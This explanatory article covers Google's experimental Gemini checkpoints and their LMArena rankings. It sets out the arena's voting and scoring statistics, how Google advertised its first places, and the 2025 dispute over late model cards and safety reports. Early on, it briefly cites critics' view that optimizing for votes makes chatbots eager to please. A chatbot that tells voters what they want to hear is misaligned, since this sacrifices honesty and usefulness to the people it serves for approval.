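# Experimental Gemini releases and the pursuit of LMArena rankings

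## How the arena turns votes into a ranking

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, which power its Gemini chatbot. From August 2024 on, Google repeatedly released "experimental" versions of these models that debuted at the top of a public chatbot ranking. Visitors to the ranking's website compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. The site was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and is now Arena; this section calls it "the arena" throughout. Critics of such rankings say that testing models in private inflates scores, that long and neatly formatted answers also inflate them, and that chasing votes makes a chatbot eager to please. Judging these criticisms requires knowing what an arena score is and how much of it is noise.

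A developer first trains a language model to predict text, which is the largest stage of training. Post-training follows and shapes how closely the model follows instructions, how long its answers are, what tone it uses, and what it refuses. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot toward answers that the reward model rates highly. The developer also saves copies of the chatbot during training, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints can have the same factual knowledge but answer in noticeably different ways. An experimental release is a Gemini checkpoint that Google offers for feedback, with no promise that it will stay available.

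### From a Berkeley project to a company

Researchers at UC Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in the spring of 2023. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the ranking, describes the arena as a project of LMSYS, a research group that also drew on Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. In September 2024 the arena moved to its own website under the name LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists greater independence as one aim of the move.

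The founders set up a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025, when the site had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. BridgeMena's *LMArena Reaches $1.7B Valuation Following $150M Series A Round* reports that the company raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation in May 2025. A second round in January 2026 raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation. The company then dropped the "LM" from its name, saying it had outgrown language models. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

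Laboratories had a practical reason to care about the ranking from early on. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper by the site's builders, argues that most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions with known answers. Such questions can leak into training data, and they capture little of an open-ended chat. The arena gets new prompts every day and has no answer key to leak. The press is presumably drawn to the arena because it gives one number per model and one name at the top. Investors saw a business that stands between the laboratories and the companies choosing among their models.

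The company that runs the arena is in an awkward position because it sells services to model developers that it also ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the arena was earning at a rate of $100 million a year from paid evaluations, and that every major laboratory used its leaderboard. Google's connection predates the company. Chiang and colleagues list it among a dozen or so backers of the original academic project, along with Microsoft and IBM. These ties are not evidence of favoritism.

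### One battle, from prompt to score

In a battle, a visitor types a request, such as one for a packing list for a week in Norway, and the arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. If the first answers don't settle which is better, the visitor can keep chatting with both models at once. The visitor ends the battle with a vote, which can go to either model, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of arena voters, describes how the models' names appear only after this vote. Votes cast after seeing the names do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

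Some of the models are private variants, unreleased models that a developer tests under code names before deciding what to publish.

LMArena then filters the votes, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) lists the main filters. If thousands of people send the same prompt, such as "hi", the arena keeps a limited number of those battles and discards the rest, which removes about a tenth of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for a little under 4% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also dropped votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

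Since May 2026, the arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-on-one chats, a tenth of which it turns into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that people voting in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been chatting with. The arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before the arena lists a model, though models usually get more before they are listed. If those votes date from before the model's public release, the arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena (2026) counted 427 models and 9.2 million votes in the main text ranking as of November 22, 2026.

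### What a gap in points means

People often call an arena score an "Elo", after the chess rating system. The early arena did use Elo, which updates both players' ratings after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games. The arena now uses the Bradley–Terry model, a change that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced in December. This statistical method from 1952 finds the set of scores that best fits all the battles at once.

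The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a single number. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the chance that A wins a battle between them is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

The 400 is a convention from chess, and it makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one. (Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with e in place of 10 and without the 400, so one unit on their scale is about 174 points on this one.) Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a score of 1,300 has no meaning by itself, and adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the predicted odds.

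If two models have scores of 1344 and 1301, the gap is 43 points and (b − a)/400 is −0.1075. Ten to that power is about 0.78, and 1/(1 + 0.78) is about 0.56, so by the formula the higher-scoring model should win about 56% of their battles. Despite this advantage, a visitor who tried the pair five or ten times might well prefer the lower-scoring model.

When the gap is smaller, the two models are almost equally likely to win a vote, so headlines can name a "number one" based on a difference that no individual user would notice. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. That seven-point lead gave Carbon an expected win rate of 51% against Argon. Against the tenth-place model, which had 1,501 points, Carbon's expected win rate was 54%.

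The arena fits the scores by finding the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. The fit can rank two models that have never faced each other. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it places A well above C. The fit can also include features of a battle besides which two models took part. The arena uses this to adjust for answer length and formatting, which it calls style control.

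### Margins of error and shared first places

Votes are noisy, so a score is an estimate. How noisy it is can be worked out on the back of an envelope. Suppose a model fights n battles against opponents of about its own strength. Its observed share of wins will then have a standard error of 0.5/√n, the usual formula for a fair coin. To convert that into points, one needs to know how much a single point is worth. Near an even match, the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is ln(10)/400 × 1/4, or 0.00144, which means that each point of score adds about 0.14 percentage points to the expected win rate. Dividing 0.5/√n by 0.00144 gives

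standard error ≈ 347 / √n points

With 3,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of 6 points, and halving that error takes four times as many votes. A 95% confidence interval, the range that should contain the true score 19 times out of 20, extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's margin of error is roughly ±12 points.

The rule ignores ties, treats the opponents' scores as known and gives every battle equal weight. It still comes close to the margins on two rankings that Arena published in the autumn of 2026:

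| Votes | 95% margin by the rule | Margin the arena published |
|---|---|---|
| 3,309 | ±12 | ±13 |
| 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±5 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2 | ±3 |

When two models have 3,000 votes each, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 9 points, which is larger than the standard error of either score. A gap of 43 points is nearly five standard errors and almost certainly real, while a gap of 5 or 10 points could easily be luck.

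Several models can share first place because the arena computes a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own, and adding one. In one autumn 2026 ranking, Google had the top two models, at 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5, and Meta's was third at 1511 ± 6. Meta's interval reaches up to 1517. The two Google intervals start at 1516 and 1517, so neither lies wholly above Meta's, and Meta's best possible rank is 1. Anthropic's model was fourth at 1507 ± 6. Its interval ends at 1513, below both of Google's, so its best possible rank is 3.

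Until November 14, 2025, the arena showed only this optimistic figure. Under that rule, all three of the leading models above would have ranked first. Chiang and colleagues showed that, with high probability, this kind of ranking does not understate any model's performance, but it offers no such protection against overstating it. The old rule also favored models with few votes, usually new ones, because their wider intervals reach higher. For example, a new model at 1290 ± 12 would share first place with an established leader at 1300 ± 3, because the new model's interval goes up to 1302 and the leader's starts at 1297. LMArena acknowledged the problem when it changed the display. Each model now has one rank, based on its score alone, and next to it a "rank spread" from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. The Gemini releases of 2024 and early 2025 all came under the old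 rule, so a "first place" from that period may have been shared.

### Which models meet

The arena chooses which models face each other, and its method for doing so has changed. The early system favored pairs for which one more vote would add the most information. Lopsided matches add little. When one model wins 90% of the time, the standard error after a given number of votes is about two-thirds larger than in an even match. Chiang and colleagues tested their rule on simulated votes. It needed 4,400 votes to estimate the table of win rates to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The saving was slight for the models' scores, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

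Later policies sample models more evenly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026 version) describes the chance of selecting each public model as "typically uniform", though new or leading models appear more often. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least a fifth of battles must include only public models.

Some pairings occur more often than others, and the most common ones would dominate the fit and distort the scores if every battle counted the same, so the arena gives rare pairings more weight. This widens the margin of error somewhat, which probably explains why two of the published margins in the table are a point larger than the rule gives.

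### What has to hold for the scores to be right

The first requirement is that the battles behind a score be a fair sample of how the model performs against the others. Weighting corrects for some models appearing more often than others, and Arena promises unbiased scores however it sets each model's odds of appearing. That promise covers only the arena's own choices. A developer who tests private variants and chooses which one to publish after seeing the results is also sampling, and weighting the battles cannot correct for that.

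The ranking also depends on conditions staying the same, because the fit pools votes from different months as if the same public had judged the same models on the same kinds of questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that voters' standards rise over time. This need not bias a ranking, since a stricter voter is stricter with both answers. But if voters start to care about different things, for example about correct code more than fluent prose, old and new votes measure different qualities. The questions change too. The battles the arena added in May 2026 lean toward coding and toward longer, harder prompts.

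Finally, all the models must be linked, either by direct comparisons or through chains of common opponents. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so two groups with no link between them would have no common scale. Raising every score in one group by 200 points would fit the votes equally well. Complete separation is unlikely on a site with millions of votes, but sparse links cause a milder version of the same problem. They arise when the arena retires old models, which can then collect no new votes.

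Giving each model a single score is a further simplification. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on movie recommendations. On the arena's scale, those win rates would correspond to leads of almost 600 and about 20 points. Thirty prompts per topic is a very small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The overall score is an average across topics, weighted by what visitors choose to ask.

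### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote for free. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. They expected most of these people to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models, which is far from a cross-section of the public. Arena (2026) claimed more than 10 million monthly users in June 2026. This growth probably makes the audience less specialized, but not necessarily representative.

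In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with no other language above 2%. Most conversations ended after a single turn. The average prompt was 95 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the average answer 269. The researchers sorted the prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the total. By mid-2024 coding accounted for 19% of votes, according to a later presentation by Chiang and colleagues. In November 2025 the arena classed only about a third of its prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level.

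Chiang and colleagues also checked how well these voters judge. They took 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, hid the models' names and gave the battles to Berkeley graduate students, who were told to verify the facts with a search engine. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers took this as validation, and it does show that the votes are quite informative.

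But the weaker models did better with ordinary voters than with the two students who checked the facts. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 76% of the wins, while the students gave it 83% and 89%. Against the small Llama-2-13B, voters gave it 81%, and the students 89% and 87%. The authors mainly attribute the extra disagreement to ordinary voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

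## Google's experimental Gemini releases and their arena scores

On August 1, 2024, Google released a checkpoint called Gemini 1.5 Pro Experimental 0801, where the last four digits are the month and day. The arena announced that the checkpoint had taken first place in its text ranking, with 1,300 points from more than 12,000 votes. It was the first Gemini model to lead the ranking. Over the next eight months, Google released at least seven more experimental checkpoints, several of which also reached first place.

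### How a release worked

Google followed this routine with Gemini-Exp-1114 in November 2024. The checkpoint took part in anonymous battles for about a week. Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model* reports that it collected more than 6,000 votes in that time. With that many votes, a score is accurate to within about 9 points either way, which is enough to tell a leading model from a middling one before the public has heard of it.

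In at least one case, Google had the arena's result before it wrote its launch material. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) introduces a family of smaller models that anyone can download. It gives the largest an arena score of 1,338, which it describes as a preliminary result received on March 8, 2025.

On release day, Google made the checkpoint public and the arena published its score and rank. The arena's posts were not neutral. A reader could easily mistake the one for the November 21 checkpoint, reproduced in TestingCatalog (2024), for Google's own advertising. It begins "Woah, huge news again from Chatbot Arena" and includes a medal emoji.

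Anyone could then try the checkpoint for free in Google AI Studio, a website where developers experiment with Google's models. Exp-1114 was available there immediately, but only later through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Other checkpoints, including 0801, were released on both on the same day. Google limited each developer to a small number of requests.

Google replaced its first experimental 1.5 Pro checkpoint, 0801, after 26 days. It released 0827 on August 27 and announced that requests addressed to 0801 would now go to the new checkpoint. Releases came faster in the autumn, when Exp-1121 followed Exp-1114 by a week and Exp-1206 came 15 days after that.

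### Google's reasons and developers' complaints

Google explained the first release in a single sentence. Logan Kilpatrick, the product manager who usually announced these checkpoints, wrote that Google was making it available "for early testing and feedback" and asked people what they thought. A developer copied the announcement into *Gemini 1.5 Pro Experimental 0801 model available in AI Studio API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, and complained that it gave no guidance on what to expect. The technical listing, which described a "mid-size multimodal model" with an input limit of two million tokens, was no help either. The developer guessed that Google had added another layer of tuning.

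The same developer asked the checkpoint what it was. At a normal randomness setting, the answer was Bard, the old name of Google's chatbot. With randomness close to zero, it was LaMDA, an earlier Google language model. Chatbots are often wrong about their own identity, so these answers reveal little about 0801, though they show how little information developers had.

When Google redirected requests from 0801 to 0827, another developer, who had found 0801 better than the standard 1.5 Pro, asked on the forum whether it was still available anywhere. According to the reply in the thread *Gemini Experimental 0801 model*, it was not, because experimental models have a limited life span and Google releases them to see how they perform in conditions closer to real use. When the developer pointed out that the request limits were too low for serious work, the reply was that the limits were deliberate,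 because nobody was supposed to build products on these models, and that Google would apply what it learned to production models.

When requests for 0801 are redirected, a developer who has spent weeks adjusting instructions until the model answers well will find the answers changing overnight, even though the developer's own program is the same. A researcher who has published results for 0801 can no longer check them, and someone who reads that it came first in the arena can no longer try it to see why.

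Still, some evidence supports the account in the forum reply. In September 2024 Google released an updated 1.5 Pro for production use. In the Gemma Team's table, this version scores 1,302 points and the August experiment 1,300. So Google seems to have tested an improved model in public and then shipped something that voters liked equally well. But Google could have done this and collected developers' feedback without a public ranking, which was useful mainly for publicity.

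### The scores

The table lists the main checkpoints from August 2024 to November 2025. A dash means no figure appears in the announcements and reports used here.

| Checkpoint | Released | Arena score | Votes | Place in text ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro Exp 0801 | Aug 1, 2024 | 1,300 | over 12,000 | 1st |
| 1.5 Pro Exp 0827 | Aug 27, 2024 | — | — | — |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | Nov 14, 2024 | 1,344 | over 6,000 | 1st, shared |
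| Gemini-Exp-1121 | Nov 21, 2024 | 20 points above Exp-1114 | — | 1st, shared |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | Dec 6, 2024 | — | — | — |
| 2.0 Flash Thinking Exp 01-21 | Jan 21, 2025 | 1,384 (in March) | — | 3rd, shared (in March) |
| 2.0 Pro Exp 02-05 | Feb 5, 2025 | 1,380 (in March) | — | 3rd, shared (in March) |
| 2.5 Pro Exp 03-25 | Mar 25, 2025 | 1,437 | — | 1st |
| 2.5 Pro Preview (I/O Edition) | early May 2025 | — | — | 1st |
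| 2.5 Pro Preview, June version | June 5, 2025 | — | — | — |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | — | — | 1st |

The two March 2025 scores come from the Gemma Team's table, and the score for 2.5 Pro Experimental comes from DeepLearning.AI's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. Scores from different months are not strictly comparable, because the arena recalculates all of them as votes come in, but the drift over this period looks small. Neowin reports 1,301 points for the Gemini that preceded Exp-1114. That model was probably the September version of 1.5 Pro, in which case its score changed by one point between November and March.

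On that assumption, Google's best score rose by 137 points in less than eight months. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the March 2025 checkpoint would win about 69% of its battles against the one from August 2024. Other companies improved almost as quickly. The September version of 1.5 Pro had almost the same score that had put 0801 in first place, but by March it was tied for 18th.

In March, the two checkpoints from early 2025 were third behind two models released since, xAI's Grok 3 with 1,412 points and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 1,411. Both were nearly 30 points ahead of the best Gemini. Google returned to first place later that month with 2.5 Pro Experimental, which was 31 points ahead of a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 35 ahead of Grok 3.

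Models that reach first place on Arena fall in the rankings quickly. Gemini 3 Pro ranked 24th in Arena's text ranking of November 18, 2026, exactly one year after its release. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 91st, the September 2024 version of 1.5 Pro 223rd, and the original Gemini Pro 342nd.

### One week in November 2024

The lead changed most quickly between November 14 and 21, 2024. Exp-1114 debuted with 1,344 points, 43 more than the previous Gemini, and shared first place with the September version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest. It also led the arena's separate ranking for questions about images. In the text ranking, it was first in mathematics, creative writing, long queries, instruction following, multi-turn conversations and hard prompts, and third in coding. With style control on, it fell to fourth overall, according to The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings*.

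Neowin said in a headline that Google's model "beats" GPT-4o, but according to its article, Exp-1114 tied with GPT-4o, winning 50% of their battles. It won 56% against OpenAI's o1-preview and 62% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4o figure is imprecise because Exp-1114's 6,000 votes were spread over many opponents, and it may have met GPT-4o only a few hundred times. With 300 battles, the standard error of a win rate is about 3 percentage points, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 44% to 56%.

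A few days later OpenAI released a new version, ChatGPT-4o-latest (2024-11-20), which took the lead. Google responded on November 21 with Exp-1121, and Kilpatrick promised better coding, reasoning and image understanding. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, reported at the time in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121* that the new Gemini held the top spot.

Exp-1121 scored 20 points higher than Exp-1114 and, according to the arena's post, tied with OpenAI's new model for first place. A 20-point lead means an expected win rate of 53%, so someone comparing the two Gemini checkpoints side by side would have had trouble telling which was the improved one.

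The post also advertised a jump from third place to first since Exp-1114, which makes the gain sound larger than it was. Exp-1114 had been joint first a week earlier, and was presumably third on the new list because two newer models, including Exp-1121, now ranked above it. If so, part of the advertised jump came from Exp-1121 pushing Exp-1114 down a place.

Google and OpenAI were tied in the ranking at both the start and end of the week, although headlines reported that the lead had changed hands. The arena could publish a score for Exp-1121 on the day of its release only because users had already been voting on the checkpoint, probably while the news about Exp-1114 was still recent.

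### How Google used the rankings

Within a week, Google was advertising its first number-one ranking. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) opened their post *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* with the news that 0801 had ranked first, both for text and for queries that include images. They added that Google had raised the request limits because of the excited response.

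In February 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors on an earnings call that Gemini and Google's image and video models "consistently top industry leaderboards". He said this was why more than 4.4 million developers used Gemini, twice as many as six months before. The rankings may well have been one reason, but Google had also cut the input price of Gemini 1.5 Flash, its most popular model among developers, by 78% in August 2024. A price cut of that size attracts customers regardless of leaderboard rankings.

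In April 2025 Pichai told investors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had "debuted at number one on the Chatbot Arena by a significant margin". Its 31-point lead over GPT-4o was large by the arena's standards and very unlikely to be due to chance, but it meant that voters would still prefer GPT-4o's answer in about 46 of every 100 battles between the two.

Google made its most prominent use of arena scores at its annual developer conference on May 20, 2025. Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, called Elo scores "a measure of progress" and said Gemini's had risen more than 300 points since the first Gemini Pro. He also said that 2.5 Pro led every category of the ranking and that the cheaper 2.5 Flash was second only to it. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a post published with the conference news, repeated the claim about 2.5 Pro and added that the model ranked first in WebDev Arena with a score of 1,415. In that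 sister ranking, people judge web pages built by the models.

A gain of 300 points is impressive. It corresponds to winning about 85% of battles against the original model, and quirks of the voting system are unlikely to account for all of it. But an arena score measures how often visitors to one website prefer a model's answers. Calling it a measure of progress assumes that the answers people prefer are better, which critics of the ranking dispute.

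The report by Google's Gemma Team also gives arena scores, placing them ahead of the standard tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The team pointed out that its largest model, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), outscored much larger open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 1,269, and DeepSeek-V3, at 1,318. This was a strong selling point for a model small enough to run on a single high-end graphics chip.

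In February 2026, Pichai told investors in *Q4 earnings call* that Google led the arena's rankings for text, image input, and image-to-video generation. Google had lost the text lead by April 8. *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a table that the Japanese bank MUFG compiled from that day's arena data, lists two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in first and second place, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in third, and Gemini 3 Pro in fifth.

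### From "experimental" to "preview"

Google labeled models "experimental" at quite different stages. It launched Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental version in December 2024 and made it generally available about two months later, on February 5, 2025. Some other experimental checkpoints never became products under their own names.

The "experimental" label began to look odd in March 2025, when Google offered 2.5 Pro Experimental, a flagship model, in the Gemini app and on the Gemini website as well as in its developer tools. Google released it without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. At the conference in May, Pichai presented the early release as a deliberate change of habit. He said Google used to save its best models for the conference but was now just as likely to ship one "on a Tuesday in March".

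Google released the next version as a preview two weeks before the conference. Johnivan (2025), in *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (I/O Edition) Outperforms OpenAI, DeepSeek Models*, described it as an update aimed mainly at coding, and it immediately took first place in WebDev Arena. On May 20, Google said that a production version of 2.5 Flash would follow in early June, with 2.5 Pro soon after.

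Previews were an improvement for developers because Google had already promised that a stable model would follow, whereas the August 2024 experiments came with no such promise. Google still released a new version about once a month that spring and announced its arena rank.

Google continued to call some features "experimental". In the same post, it applied the term to Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before answering. Only selected testers could use Deep Think at first. For the main models, "preview" became the usual label, as in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 2026.

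Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Google put it into products with billions of users, and it led the arena's rankings for text, web development and images. DeepLearning.AI's *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* suggested in its title that the lead might be temporary, and by April Anthropic's models had overtaken Gemini 3 Pro in the text ranking.

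### Gemini 4 in the autumn of 2026

For much of 2026 Google released only models from its cheaper Flash line. According to LMArena's changelog, Gemini 3.5 Flash joined the text ranking in May, 3.7 Flash in August and 3.8 Flash on September 2. They did well for their price. In mid-November 3.8 Flash was still in the top eleven, about 30 points behind the leader.

In late September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place with 1,509 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon joined the ranking on September 30 and overtook it with 1,525. At that point, Google was rolling Argon out only to selected users, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Argon reached ordinary users about two weeks later, judging by *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* (黄, 2026), an article on Google's autumn results.

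Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that access was again limited to selected users. According to Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026), organizations that defend against cyberattacks got it first. Carbon entered the arena's text ranking in the week of November 9 to 15. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the arena's rankings, gives it 1,526 points, four more than Argon, from 4,273 votes and treats the two models as tied.

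Public access was part of Google's routine in 2024, and anyone could try 0801 in AI Studio on the day it ranked first. For about two weeks in October 2026, however, the top-ranked model on LMArena was one that most people could not use in Google's own products.

A third model, Gemini 4 Neon, was easier to get. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google launched it in the third week of November and put it in the Gemini app in place of Argon. Google now held the top three places in the text ranking. On November 18, Carbon had 1,526 points, Argon 1,521 and Neon 1,518. Arena's overview page listed Carbon as "5 points above rank 2", with no margin of error beside the figure.

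Four days later the scores were 1,528, 1,520 and 1,512, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026). Neon had lost six points since the 18th, which can easily happen to a new model with few votes. It was now tied with Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,512, so Google held all of the top three places only because of a tie-break.

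## The experimental label and delayed safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on March 25, 2025, and it went straight to first place on LMArena. Google did not publish a model card for it until 22 days later. Critics said Google had broken its promises to governments. Google denied this and said it had tested the model for safety before releasing it.

### What Google had promised

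In 2019, Google was one of the first companies to propose model cards, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). Google sometimes revises a card after publishing it. It also publishes technical reports, which go into more detail about what a model can do and where it fails. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares these reports to academic papers.

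In July 2023 Google and six other companies agreed to a list of voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth requires a report for every significant new public release. Each report should include:

- the safety evaluations, with tests for dangerous capabilities where disclosure is responsible
- limitations that affect what the model is suitable for
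- effects on society, such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave

The commitment covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives no deadline for the report and makes no exception for experimental models.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and Google was among the top six, which all scored at least 60%. But the researchers found much of the commitments' wording vague, and nobody had set up a way to check whether companies complied.

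Google made similar promises in October 2023, under a voluntary G7 code, and again in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul text, in which 16 companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them. Paragraph VII requires them to disclose publicly how they do this, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Paragraph VIII, which has no exception for secrets, requires them to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, "if at all".

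### Google's explanation

On April 3, nine days after the release, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was experimental. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests. According to TIME's later summary of the interview, Google makes limited experimental releases to collect feedback and improve the model, then publishes the card when the model is ready for production.

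This policy makes some sense for the 2024 checkpoints. Google replaced Exp-1114 after a week, so a card that took three weeks to write would have described an outdated model. People mostly used those checkpoints on a website for developers, with tight limits on requests. But the policy also means that Google can release and withdraw a model without the public ever seeing its safety results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to describe as a limited, experimental release. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Days before Doshi's interview, Google had opened it to all free Gemini users, hundreds of millions of people by TIME's account, and announced that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

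TechCrunch also found no model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model had been generally available since February, so experimental status could not be the reason it lacked one.

### Three versions of the card

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in the magazine Fortune on April 9, brought the dispute to a wider audience. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had told Nolan and Kahn a week earlier that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that documentation was "forthcoming". It did not answer their question about whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model.

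Their article also gives the critics' main argument. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that companies unable to keep such basic promises were "releasing models too quickly". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that nobody would accept a car or a plane sold before its maker had looked into its safety.

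Google published the card on April 16. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight. By then Google was calling the model a "preview", which fits Doshi's account that the card would come at a later stage. Bankston called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Bankston saw two possible reasons for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have decided to withhold the results until all its users had the model.

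Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments. It promised a fuller report, but only "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions that Google had trained further for special purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, since that training can change a model's behavior considerably.

Other critics noticed that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's procedure for detecting dangerous capabilities. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) quotes two of them. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said the card contained too little information to verify Google's promises. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. If so, Google had published no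 such results for the experimental checkpoints that had topped the arena since August.

Google published the missing results on April 28 in a 17-page version of the card. It revised the card again on May 9 to cover the new preview version, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06), this time only about three days after the model's release. The full technical report followed in late June, about three months after the public first used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

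### What the tests found

The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contains results that users would have had reason to want in March. The Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to give early warning.

The March model reached no critical level, but it passed one alert threshold, for help with cyberattacks. A model reaches the corresponding critical level when it could make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Google thought it possible that a revision would reach that level in the next few months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. The model still failed most of the hardest tasks, solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges in a new cybersecurity benchmark and 1 of 13 in an older set.

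It is unclear whether Google had these results before the release. In April, Google told Fortune that it had done two kinds of testing beforehand: development evaluations, which monitor a model during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which people outside the development team carry out. The card lists the Frontier Safety Framework tests separately and gives no dates for them. According to the card, Google does not run these tests on every model. If one model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level.

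Google wrote in the card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This suggests that Google may have relied on the earlier model's results when it released 2.5 Pro. If so, Doshi was right that safety tests had come first, and Bankston was also right to suspect that some of the testing was unfinished. 2.5 Pro did stay below the critical level, but with a smaller safety margin than Gemini 2.0.

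### Whether Google broke its promises

Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within the scope of the White House commitments. It was far more capable than GPT-4 and the other models that the commitments list as examples of the 2023 frontier. According to Google, it also led the field at release, although the model card puts it behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one software engineering test (63.8% against 70.3%). Wang and colleagues point out that when more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. Gemini 2.5 Pro also met that definition.

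Nor does the experimental label help Google here. The commitment applies to public releases, and anyone could use this model.

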